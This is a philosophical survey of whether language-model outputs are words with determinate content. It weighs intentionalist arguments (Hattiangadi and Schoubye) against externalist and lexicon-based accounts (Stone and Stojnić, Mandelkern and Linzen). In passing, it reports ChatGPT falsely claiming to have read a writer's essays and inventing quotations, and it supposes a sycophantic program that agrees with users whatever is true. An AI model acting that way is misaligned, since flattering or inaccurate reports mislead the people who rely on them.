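# Do Language Model Outputs Have Determinate Content? Externalist Theories of Meaning and Their Critics

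## What it takes for a string of words to have content

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, piece by piece, how the text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the chatbot will almost certainly output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Most users take that string for an ordinary, true English sentence. Philosophers of language disagree about whether these users are right, because several leading theories tie the meaning of words to a speaker's intentions, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has any.

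At least four questions arise about the Madrid string:

- Is it a sentence of English, or a row of characters that looks like one?
- Do its words refer to anything, and does the whole have truth conditions, that is, conditions under which it would be true?
- Does the chatbot itself mean anything by it?
- Does anyone assert it, whether the chatbot or the company behind it?

The dispute over content is about the string of words, and so about English, reference and truth conditions. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) use the Madrid output as their example and explicitly set aside what Claude means by it. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) sets aside speech acts, such as asserting or promising, along with intelligence and consciousness. Someone can therefore hold that the chatbot means and asserts nothing,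 and still think that its sentence is true.

### Content, reference and two kinds of meaning

The content of a sentence on an occasion, which philosophers also call the proposition it expresses, is the way things must be for the sentence to be true on that occasion. "The bakery is closed today" has one content on Sunday and another on Monday. Content is determinate when there is a fact about which proposition, or which narrow range of propositions, the sentence expresses. The definition allows a range because few ordinary sentences are perfectly precise. "Madrid" might cover the municipality alone or the suburbs as well, but nobody concludes that a sentence about Spain's capital lacks content. If nothing settled whether a string containing "Madrid" was about the Spanish city or a small town in Iowa with the same name, however, its content would be indeterminate.

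Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, such as the relation between "Madrid" and the city. Stone and Stojnić take an everyday example from a column by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, who asked GPT-5 for children's camps on two odd days. It produced almost a dozen names, all of real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. Klein treated the names as referring when he matched them to places in the world.

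Semantics is the study of what expressions mean, and metasemantics is the study of what makes them mean it. The fact that "dog" applies to dogs is part of English semantics. Why it applies to dogs is a metasemantic question, and the letters alone don't answer it, since the word might have meant what "cat" means, as Open University teaching material points out. Most of the argument about chatbots is also metasemantic. It concerns whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its English meaning, which nobody disputes, when a chatbot produces it, and if so, what gives it that meaning.

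Speaker meaning, which is what a person meant to convey, can differ from semantic meaning, which is what the words mean. Saul Kripke developed this contrast in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). In his example, one burglar tells another, "The cops are around the corner" (retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan*). The words mean that the police are nearby, but the burglar may well mean that it is time to run. The same distinction applies to reference. Two men see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and agree that "Jones" is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but in a sense the men are referring to Smith.

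Words can also have a content that their speaker never had in mind. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who wants the patient Mary to have her medicine at six. His watch stopped an hour ago at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. He looks at the watch, points at the room he thinks is Mary's, and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." A nurse who gives the medicine to Jane at seven can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The example challenges any theory that requires words to match intentions closely. However, the doctor did intend to communicate something, whereas a chatbot may have no communicative intentions.

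A string of words must have content before it can be true or false, or be used to assert anything. It can have content without being asserted, as when an actor announces on stage that the ship has sunk. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was really reading them. The output read "I am actually reading them—every word" and went on to credit her with lines that she had not written. Stone and Stojnić observe that anyone who calls this false has granted that it expresses a claim. A sceptic can instead say that ChatGPT produced text that readers are prone to take for a false claim. Stone and Stojnić find such descriptions cumbersome, which counts against the sceptical view but does not refute it.

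### Intentions and surroundings

Intentionalism is the view that an expression has content on an occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions. Its modern form grew out of Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from communicative meaning, as when three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. He rejected a causal account of communicative meaning, on which a sign means something if it tends to be caused by an attitude in speakers and to cause one in hearers. His own account, which the University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning* sets out in stages, requires three intentions. A conductor who means that the bus is full intends the driver to believe that it is full, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief because of that recognition. The last two requirements exclude trickery. A thief who drops a rival's glove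 at the scene intends the police to believe that the rival was there, but he does not intend them to recognise that intention, because his plan would then fail.

So far this is a theory of what speakers mean, but Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words, too, through the intentions of the people who use them. The British Academy's *Paul Grice* calls this a "heroic two-stage attempt". David Kaplan later held that intentions also settle which word a person has uttered and what a pointing word such as "that" refers to. An old objection is that on such a view words would mean whatever we choose, as Humpty Dumpty claims in Lewis Carroll's story. But intentionalists need only hold that intention is necessary for meaning, not that it is sufficient. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) relies on intentionalism to reach the conclusion in its title,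 and it accepts that convention limits what a speaker can intend. A woman in Toronto cannot say "There is something in the boot" and intend "boot" to mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her that way.

Externalism is the view that meaning depends at least partly on facts outside the user's mind, such as causal history or a community's usage. The standard argument for it is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth case of 1975. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) retells it for computer scientists. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. At a time when nobody knows any chemistry, speakers on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water" and would describe it in the same way. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin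 Earth, so an Earth speaker who called the Twin Earth liquid "water" would be wrong. The difference comes from the liquid each community has been dealing with, not from the speakers' beliefs. Putnam added that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a community's usage also helps fix the content of a person's thoughts.

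Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) argues for externalism about names. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011) notes that most people know no description that fits only Cicero or only Richard Feynman. They still use the names successfully. Kripke also imagines that Kurt Gödel stole his incompleteness theorem from a man called Schmidt. He judges that someone who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem would still be referring to Gödel when using his name.

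Not everyone shares that judgement. In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues tested a version of the story on experimental subjects, and 58% of the Westerners gave Kripke's answer, compared with 29% of the East Asians. Heck, in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*, objects that the researchers asked whom a character was "talking about", which can concern either the name or the person using it. Heck tried a parallel question about a girl who speaks of "the baseball player" in her apartment complex. She has in mind Bob, who has lied to her about his career, but the description actually fits a neighbour, Lily. Of 39 people, 38 answered Bob. This shows that such a question can elicit answers about speaker's reference, but not that Machery's subjects understood theirs that way, so the disagreement over Gödel may still be real.

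Externalism and intentionalism can both be true because, as Grindrod stresses, externalism requires only that outside facts play some part in determining content. A moderate externalist holds that history or community settles what a word refers to, but that the speaker must still have an intention that connects the word to that history. Kripke held a view of this kind. On his account, a person who picks up a name must have a deferential intention, which is an intention to use the name with the same reference as the people they learned it from. Someone who gives the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark because they like the sound has no such intention, and does not refer to the emperor when they call the animal.

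A pure externalist drops even the requirement of a deferential intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take this position on artificial systems, holding that the right causal relations to the environment are enough. The pure and moderate views seldom differ about human speakers, who have the deferential intention anyway. But if a chatbot has no intentions, its "Madrid" can refer to the city only on the pure view. Mandelkern and Linzen look for a position between the two. They suggest that if reference does require an intention, it is a very undemanding one, roughly the intention to take part in a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that a model could not have it.

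Kripke's ideas are also in tension with Grice's programme. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to meet the conditions for being the word's semantic referent. *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project* (Bianchi 2019) argues that this makes the notion unfit for explaining semantic reference, as Griceans want to do. The difficulty is that the definition already mentions semantic reference.

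Some philosophers locate meaning in the inferences that connect words rather than in reference. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts views by which systems they attribute meaning to, by the kind of meaning (inferential or referential), and by whether internal or external causes ground reference. He counts sixteen possible positions and finds that people have argued for only five.

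### How a language model produces text

Engineers first choose a set of model tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so a set for English will probably contain "ea" but not "aa". Each token has a number, which the model converts into a vector, a long list of numerical values. A type of network called a transformer then revises each vector according to the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". The model uses the result to compute the probability that each token in the set comes next. In pre-training, it makes these predictions over enormous quantities of existing text, while an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal values to reduce the error. Later, people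 rate outputs, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of text they prefer. When a user types a question, the program samples a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A "temperature" setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Many products also supply search results or have the model generate intermediate reasoning, but Stone and Stojnić argue that these additions only constrain a choice still driven by the same learned preferences. Nobody at the company chooses the sentence about Madrid the way somebody once chose the wording of a railway announcement.

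### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence or facts underdetermine an interpretation when they fail to settle which interpretation is right. An interpretation is indeterminate when no fact at all settles it. Suppose an old diary contains Stone and Stojnić's example sentence, "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." English has two words spelled "racket," one for sports equipment and one for a noise, and the dictionary underdetermines which of them is in the diary. If the diarist meant the noise, an intentionalist will say that settles the matter, even if the diarist is long dead and no reader can find out what she meant. The entry would be indeterminate only if neither her intention, the surrounding text, nor anything else settled which word it contains.

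Arguments about chatbots often move from underdetermination to indeterminacy, but that step needs a further premise. Mandelkern and Linzen mention the complaint that a model has access only to the form of words, and that form underdetermines reference. They reply that the words in its training text also have histories of use, which can fix reference whether or not the model has access to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that when a sentence allows several readings, only an intention could select one, so for a chatbot there is "no fact of the matter". Both sides can agree that form settles very little, but they differ over which other facts can settle more.

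Even if histories of use help determine content, a model's outputs could still be indeterminate to a milder degree. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once because its training data is diverse, and that this could make its reference considerably less definite. They add that the same is plausibly true of people, to a lesser extent. A string with a few candidate contents still has an advantage over a string with none, since it may be true on every candidate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an output meaningless when nothing selects a unique proposition. One could deny that the lack of a unique proposition makes an output meaningless and still accept everything they claim about what chatbots intend.

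## Accidental inscriptions: when marks are words and when they only look like words

We can ask which proposition the Madrid string expresses only if the string consists of words. On most views, marks can have the exact form of a sentence without being one. Philosophers usually illustrate this with examples of marks left by ants or waves.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant whose path through the sand happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it was not trying to draw anyone. Putnam denies that the line depicts Churchill, and he says the same of a line that happens to form the letters of Churchill's name. He concludes that resemblance is not enough for representation.

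Two literary theorists, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar case in *Against Theory* (1982). A walker on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. A wave then washes up and recedes, leaving the next stanza beneath the first. She might decide that somebody is responsible, perhaps the poet's ghost. But if she decides that it was an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, she should stop regarding the marks as a poem, or even as words. They were arguing against critics who treat an author's intention as something a reader may add to a text's meaning or leave out. Knapp and Michaels think that marks made without an intention have no meaning.

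Mandelkern and Linzen contrast an accidental string with an ordinary one. Ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message containing the same string. Luke's message is false, because it was Gödel who proved this, and it could not be false about Peano unless "Peano" referred to him. The ants' pattern is not false about anybody. An onlooker can read a message into it, but Mandelkern and Linzen compare that to reading an omen into an eagle's flight. They think the two strings differ because Luke's "Peano" traces back through other people's uses to Peano himself, while the ants' pattern has no such history.

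All agree that shape alone does not give marks meaning, but Knapp and Michaels think accidental marks lack an intention, while Mandelkern and Linzen think they lack a history. Ants and waves cannot settle this disagreement, because they have neither intentions nor a history of learning words. A language model may also lack intentions, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the two explanations lead to different conclusions about whether its outputs have meaning.

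### Shape and intention

The simplest theory of words identifies a word with its spelling, so any marks of the right shape count as an occurrence of the word. Kaplan (1990), in *Words*, calls this the typesetter's conception and argues that it miscounts words. "Colour" and "color" are the same word, spelled differently by Canadians and Americans. "Base" is two words, one for the bottom of something and one meaning "low". Hawthorne and Lepore (2011), in *On Words*, dispute much else in Kaplan's paper but accept this point. They count twenty spellings of "color" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, eighteen of them obsolete, and note that a written word has hardly anything in common with the same word in Braille or semaphore. They allow that people sometimes use "word" for a shape, as when someone says that the word "color" has five letters.

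Kaplan's own answer is that intention decides. He imagines an experiment in which he says a name, and the subject counts to five and then repeats it. The subject is sincere and is paid for each success. Even if he has a squeaky voice or a hearing defect, or wears filters on his ears and mouth that distort the sound almost without limit, we would still agree that he is repeating the name he heard as well as he can. But a subject who ignores what he hears and says names at random has not repeated the name, even if one of his happens to sound just as close to it. Resemblance is therefore only evidence of which word a person has produced. Kaplan admits that he cannot say how the mind links the name heard to the name spoken, and he draws that part of the process as a black box.

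Hawthorne and Lepore object that hardly anyone who uses a word remembers an earlier performance of it and intends to repeat that one. Stojnić (2021) notes in *Just Words* that Kaplan can avoid this objection by requiring only an intention to produce the word. But Hawthorne and Lepore also deny that intending is enough. They think that someone who tries to say "dog" but only grunts has failed to say it, and they require a performance to meet the local community's standards. They also doubt that we can find an informative general rule for when two utterances are of the same word.

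Hawthorne and Lepore also criticize Kaplan's description of a word as a long-lived object made up of its utterances and inscriptions. They argue that one can reject the typesetter's conception and still treat words as abstract, just as a species is not itself an animal although history determines which animals belong to it. In his reply, *Words on Words* (2011), Kaplan gives up most of his terminology and compares the occurrences of a word to members of his family, who look nothing alike but share an ancestor. He keeps his position on intention, where he reports "a real disagreement".

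Cappelen had already attacked the intention requirement in *Intentions in Words* (1999). As Stojnić reports the argument, Cappelen compares two indistinguishable inscriptions, one that somebody wrote and one that came about by accident, and finds it bizarre to call only the first a word. A person who finds "Nice day today" in randomly generated marks can hold them up to tell a friend that it is a nice day. Stojnić accepts that the friend would get the message but denies that the marks must therefore be English. The person holding them up means something by doing so, and the marks' chance resemblance to English words makes it easy to see what. This reply seems right, since people can also communicate with a raised eyebrow, which nobody counts as a word.

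Dropping the intention requirement also makes it hard to say which word an accidental inscription is. *Good 'Cat', Bad 'Act'* (2020) raises this problem for philosophers who think words need no intention behind them but can have incorrect occurrences. Driftwood might wash up in the shape of "cat". If misspelt words are still words, and nobody's intention settles which word this is, the driftwood could equally be a misspelling of "act" or of countless other words. Counting accidental inscriptions as words only when they are perfectly spelt would avoid this difficulty, but a perfectly spelt "racket" in the sand could still be either of two words.

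### Selection from a lexicon

Stojnić agrees with Cappelen that a word needs no intention, but does not think that looking like a word is sufficient, or even necessary, for being one. The account begins from psychologists' models of speech, in which a speaker first forms a thought that is not yet in words. The thought's concepts activate entries in the speaker's mental lexicon, the long-term store of words, and the activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" and, more weakly, "cat". The most active entry is selected, and later stages give it a grammatical form, a sequence of sounds and finally a set of movements.

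This competition is automatic and sometimes goes wrong, as when a speaker who wants "racquet" says "bat". Kaplan knew of such cases, in which a person says "Eleanor" and means "Harriett", but he thought them exotic. Stojnić takes them to show that the winning entry determines which word the speaker has produced, whatever the speaker intended. A defender of Kaplan could suppose that the speaker also unconsciously intended to say "bat". Stojnić answers that "bat" won because it was more active, not because anyone intended it. An intention the speaker was unaware of would also not give speakers the authority over their words that Kaplan wanted them to have.

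The second half of the account connects one speaker's entries with another's. Two people use the same word if their entries for it trace back, through a chain of people learning from one another, to the same act of coining. Words with a common ancestor can develop different meanings, as with English "parent" and Italian "parente" (a relative), which both come from the Latin *parēns*. Stojnić's explanation is that speakers often coin a word without noticing, by settling on a new meaning for an old form, which starts a new chain.

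Stojnić counts even a grunt as an occurrence of "dog" if the entry for "dog" was selected and only the speaker's articulation failed. Listeners may be unable to tell, but Stojnić regards that as a problem about how we find out which word it was. A sneeze that sounds exactly like "word" is not a word on this account.

### From speakers to networks

Stone and Stojnić apply this account to chatbots. If a wave leaves marks that spell "Spain", no store of words helped produce them. The same is true if someone who has never encountered English happens to scratch "racket" on a wall. A language model, by contrast, has received inscriptions of "Spain" from people who were using the word, and its training has left lasting traces that affect what it produces.

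Mere exposure would not be enough. A person who knows only the sporting "racket" and hears "Cut the racket!" has to work out that this is a different word. Listeners also have to find the boundaries between words, since "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". Stone and Stojnić hold that learning a word consists partly in making such inferences well, so they need to show that a model does something comparable.

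Stone and Stojnić point to training. At first the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" vary at random. Some occurrences have "tennis" and "serve" nearby, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that their vectors help to predict such words. It adjusts the vectors for other occurrences to help predict words like "din" and "banging". In time two stable patterns form, and these become active again when the model generates text. They conclude that a chatbot produces its output by selecting among learned items with the right ancestry, so its words are English words.

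The conclusion depends on whether "selection" means the same thing in both cases. In the 2021 paper, Stojnić denied that parrots and recording devices produce words, partly because they have no human mental lexicon or language faculty. A language model has neither, so the later argument requires a broader condition, such as one based on psychological models of speech. In most of these models, selecting an entry means activating a permanent element of a network so that it shapes what follows. That element is the entry for "racket" because of its connections to other elements, not because of anything stored inside it. An artificial network could meet this description.

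However, a speaker's selection starts from a message, while Stone and Stojnić themselves say that chatbots generally have no input data that they must put into words. But Stojnić identifies the word by the entry that was selected, not the one the speaker was aiming at, so a selection without a target could still yield a definite word.

The final step is more troublesome. In a speaker, the most active entry is selected and then controls pronunciation. In a chatbot, the last step is a random draw among tokens, which may be mere fragments of words. A token that spells "racket" can stand for either word, so the draw is not itself a choice between words. If the model has anything like lexical entries, they must be the patterns of activation that make some tokens more probable than others. Stone and Stojnić concede that such patterns are hard to analyse, and they cite evidence that networks distinguish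 word senses. But that evidence comes mainly from BERT, a model designed to analyse existing text, not to write replies. It supports the claim that networks sort the words they process by sense. To show that these distinctions also control the output, researchers would have to alter the patterns and see whether different words came out.

In one of Stojnić's examples, a speaker says "My grandmother lied" but means that she died. Either "lied" won the competition, or "died" won and the speaker mispronounced it. For Stojnić, the speaker utters "lied" in the first case and "died" in the second, even though the two sound the same. When one token spells a whole word, a chatbot cannot make the second kind of error, because there is no later stage at which a correctly selected word could go wrong. When a word is split into several tokens, sampling a wrong one partway through could produce something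 like a misspelling. Broadly, speakers and networks both produce words by activating learned items, but a network has no clear counterpart to the moment when one entry wins.

### From the ant to the glitch token

The table shows how each theory applies to a series of cases, ranging from pure accident to an ordinary chatbot and then back towards accident. Suppose every producer in the table makes something with the standard form of an English word, such as "Spain". The community-standards column gives Cappelen's position, that an inscription must meet a community's standards but needs no intention behind it. The last column gives Stojnić's account, as Stone and Stojnić extend it to machines.

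| Producer | Shape | Intention | Community standards | Selection and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Word | Not a word | Word | Not a word |
| Random letter generator | Word | Not a word | Word | Not a word |
| Parrot | Word | Not a word, if it only mimics | Word | Not a word |
| Photocopier | Word | The original writer's word | Word | The original writer's word |
| Model, ordinary settings | Word | Word only if the model has intentions | Word | Word |
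| Model, near-noise temperature | Word | Probably not a word | Word | Probably not a word |
| Model, after a glitch token | Word | Word only if the model has intentions | Word | Depends on what went wrong |

The shape and community-standards columns agree because every string in the table is spelled perfectly. They would differ for "Spian", which readers might accept as a version of "Spain". A supporter of either theory can say without further argument that chatbots output English words, but only in a sense in which ants do too. That would not make the ants' string a false claim about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen use "word" in a similarly thin sense, for any concrete string of symbols, so that nobody can deny that models output words. The dispute over content is then about whether those words refer.

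The parrot is a harder case than the ant because it learned its sounds from people who were using them as words. Grindrod nevertheless begins by grouping it with the ant as an animal that reproduces the form of a sentence without using it meaningfully. Stojnić excludes it because a parrot copies a sound without processing it as language. Anyone who calls chatbots parrots must therefore say whether they mean that chatbots have no intentions or that they have no lexicon. On Stojnić's theory, only the second claim would show that the outputs are not words, and it is the one that evidence about the inside of a network could refute.

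A photocopier has neither intentions nor a lexicon, yet it would be odd to say that a photocopied letter contains no words. Kaplan and Stojnić can both avoid this conclusion by attributing the words to the person who wrote the original. Similarly, Luke's phone produces the shapes on his friend's screen, but Luke chose the words. Kaplan did not develop this answer, and he remarked that he had not resolved how to treat words sent through electronic media. How a copy keeps the meaning of its original is a separate question. The answer is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it may output a sentence that nobody has written before, and such a sentence has no single original.

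Raising the temperature gradually moves a model from this position to nearly random generation. If the network gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the program makes that token's probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that after "Madrid is the capital of" the token for "Spain" scores five points more than the token for "Sweden". At *T* = 1, "Spain" is about 148 times as likely as "Sweden". At *T* = 5 it is only 2.7 times as likely, and at *T* = 50 the two are almost equally likely, as are tens of thousands of other tokens. The network still computes its scores, but they hardly affect which token is chosen.

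At that setting the model resembles a random letter generator, except that its list of tokens includes many whole words, which are there because people used them so often in the text from which engineers built the list. If "Spain" comes up, the string has an ancestry in human use even though the model picked it by chance. Stojnić's account requires both that history and a learned item that selects the word. No learned item selected "Spain" here, so the output should not count. Someone who thinks only ancestry matters might well disagree, and compare the model to a person drawing printed words from a hat. That comparison fails when fragments such as "Sp" and "ain" fall together by chance, and the result is much more like the ants' pattern.

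The network's influence shrinks continuously as the temperature rises, so no particular temperature marks the point at which selection stops. Yet a string is supposed either to be a word or not. A supporter of Stojnić's account could accept borderline cases, which are common with other concepts, and ordinary chatbot settings are far from the border. But the example does show that, on this theory, fluent-looking text may not contain words, because a near-random draw could, very rarely, produce a string that looks like a perfect sentence.

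Glitch tokens are entries in a model's token list that appeared so rarely in its training text that the model never learned useful vectors for them. A prompt that includes one can trigger bizarre output. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat such a token and it outputs "distribute", this is not a repetition by Kaplan's test. For Stone and Stojnić, whether it is the English word "distribute" depends on the kind of error. They allow that such an output may contain a different word from the one it appears to contain, or no word. If the faulty input activated the learned pattern for "distribute", the output is a real word in the wrong place, as when a speaker says "bat" for "racquet". If the input disrupted the network so badly that no learned pattern was responsible, the letters on the screen are no more an English word than those left by the wave. A user who sees only the screen cannot tell which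 happened.

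## The argument that outputs are meaningless because nobody intends them

Even if a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" consists of English words, it may lack the content that the sentence has when a person writes it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it has no content at all:

1. An expression has content on an occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
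3. So the outputs of language models have no content.

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, which covers correct answers as much as invented ones.

### From arbitrary conventions to intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous and context-dependent sentences, where the speaker's intention seems to determine the reading. These cases alone would not show that every output is meaningless, because a chatbot might still produce a sentence with only one reading, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more general argument for the first premise.

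The argument starts from the point that shape alone gives marks no meaning, as in the examples of the ants and the waves. As David Lewis pointed out, there are infinitely many possible languages, and so infinitely many ways to interpret the same marks. In some possible language, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that snow is white. Convention gives the sentence its English meaning, but conventions are arbitrary, and English might never have existed if the Angles and Saxons had died out before they reached Britain. Communication also requires a speaker and her audience to interpret the sentence the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that something must tie a speaker to a particular set of conventions on each occasion, and that her intention does this. They think that to express a proposition, she needs a belief about what the sentence means in her language, an intention or desire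 to express that proposition, and a belief about how other people, or she herself later, will interpret the sentence.

An opponent can accept that conventions are arbitrary but deny that the producer's intention decides which one applies. The side of the road people drive on is also an arbitrary convention, but the Canadian rule applies to a driver in Toronto because of where she is, whatever she intends. Stojnić's account of words offers a comparable tie for language in the learned item that produced the word and that item's history. The example of "boot", which can mean different things in Britain and Canada, shows at most that intention settles which convention applies for a speaker who could be using either dialect. It doesn't rule out something else settling it for a producer without intentions.

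### Intentions that nobody notices

The requirement may seem to over-intellectualise ordinary speech, since a small child can use many words competently without having the concept of a convention or of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the necessary attitudes can be implicit. Unlike an explicit belief, which is made up of concepts and which the believer can put into words, an implicit attitude stores information in some other form and shows in behaviour, though the person may be unable to express it.

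On their account, a woman who understands English has a concept for each expression she knows. Her implicit beliefs about meaning consist in the match between these concepts and the expressions, and her implicit intentions consist in the way her thoughts lead to her words. If she says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" because she believes it, she implicitly intends to communicate that belief, without any separate act of intending.

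This makes the first premise easier to accept, since even a child meets the condition, but the second harder to defend. A model would come close to meeting the condition if it had internal states that represented Madrid and Spain and caused the output in the right way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore have to show that models lack such states, not just that models never reflect on what they are doing.

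### Tokens, training and chance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw some of their evidence from model tokens, which reflect frequency rather than meaning and so often don't match words or their meaningful parts. They argue that the text has therefore lost information about its units of meaning before the model processes it. They add that "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. Engineers also use transformers for images, brain scans and proteins, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing available to a transformer indicates whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

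None of this shows that the lost information cannot be recovered. A telegraph operator can understand a message even though the individual dots and dashes mean nothing. Stone and Stojnić cite experiments suggesting that human learners and computer models use similar statistical evidence to find the boundaries between words. The point about "bat" holds only for the initial vector, which the transformer then revises according to the surrounding text. The same design can serve for both proteins and English, but training gives the two networks very different internal values.

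Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that any set of vectors allows infinitely many interpretations, but so does any pattern of brain activity. Since they accept the externalist idea that outside facts help fix what people refer to, they need to explain why such facts could not do the same for a network.

They also argue that because models learn by predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has must be about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention must be to predict the next one. They compare the model with a New Yorker giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train runs from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it and wants to answer sincerely. A model, they claim, has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only stored information about which tokens tend to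 follow "Ja", "ck" and "son".

However, the goal of a training process doesn't settle what the process produces. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it has produced people with beliefs about trains. Learning to predict text about New York might likewise lead a network to represent facts about New York. Whether it does depends on what happens inside the network. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) similarly argues that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to give further justification.

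Stone and Stojnić offer different evidence, although they reject the conclusion that outputs are meaningless. Training based on people's ratings relies on a reward model, a program that scores possible outputs. Nothing guarantees that the scores favour any particular proposition. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. A sycophantic program might output "Yes, it's P" if P is right but "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, favouring the word "yes" regardless of what it conveys.

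They add that on theories such as Michael Bratman's, an intention commits an agent to an outcome and rules out some further deliberation. It is unclear whether selecting high-scoring text involves any such commitment. A Gricean speaker also aims to change her audience's beliefs by getting them to recognise that aim, whereas the scores reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the beliefs of the person using the chatbot.

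This is a good case against Gricean intentions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye require much less. They allow that a thought that leads to a matching sentence can count as an implicit intention. Their argument works only if "intention" means the same in both premises. The first premise is plausible in the undemanding sense, but the best evidence for the second concerns the demanding sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining evidence is the randomness of sampling. A speaker can put a belief in several ways that all express the same proposition. But a model samples among tokens that may lead to contradictory answers, and each choice constrains the later ones, so it can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions. How often this happens varies greatly. They report that temperatures of about 0.7 or 0.8 give the best text. If "Spain" scores five points more than "Sweden", as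 in the earlier example, a temperature of 0.7 makes it more than 1,200 times as likely, so almost every run will give the same answer. But if a user asks for the source of an obscure quotation, the probabilities may be spread over many names, and it is then hard to believe that the model intends whichever name comes up.

Randomness therefore counts against intentions behind some outputs, but not all. An operator could also remove the randomness by having the program always pick the most probable token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably not accept that this gave the outputs meaning, so their case must rest on something other than randomness.

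### The octopus and the limits of text

The worry that models cannot connect words to things because they learn from text alone has an earlier source in Bender and Koller's (2020) *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and communicative intent, formally a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. A second relation pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays constant across contexts. They argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither relation.

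In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict one islander's replies from patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and replies in his place. The octopus handles small talk well. It could not pick out a coconut or a rope, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can still reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply often followed similar messages. But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller gave the same request to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and it output "You're not going to get away with this!"

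Chatbots now usually give sensible answers to questions of this kind, so the example no longer describes how models behave. Bender and Koller could reply that sensible answers still don't amount to understanding. But even if the octopus understands nothing, its messages could still have content. Bender and Koller themselves write that the islander works out the conventional meaning English associates with those messages. An externalist could accept the whole story and add that "coconut" in the octopus's message refers to coconuts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish their argument from this one, and they grant that a person can use the name "Aristotle" competently without ever having had contact with him.

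The claim that models learn from text alone is also out of date for many systems. Bender and Koller restrict the term "language model" to systems trained only to predict strings. By 2026 the leading chatbots process images as well as text, and training on captioned pictures gives a network information about things outside language, such as what coconuts look like. Many systems can also search the web, or run a program and use the result. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from Java code without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They take a program's meaning to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, which nothing in the training data shows. During training, developers now commonly run the code a model generates and reward programs that work, which supplies some of the missing information.

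None of this gives a system communicative intentions. A network also converts pictures into vectors, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that vectors allow many interpretations. Stone and Stojnić think search, tools and step-by-step reasoning obscure the basis on which a system chooses its output, which makes communicative intentions harder to attribute. Training on images weakens the case that models cannot represent the world, but it doesn't settle whether they intend to communicate anything about it.

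### Ersatz meaning

If outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that they seem meaningful and that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain both facts by ersatz meaning, which is meaning that readers pretend a meaningless string has. A passer-by who finds an ant's trail shaped like an English sentence will automatically read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If pressed, she will readily agree that the trail itself means nothing.

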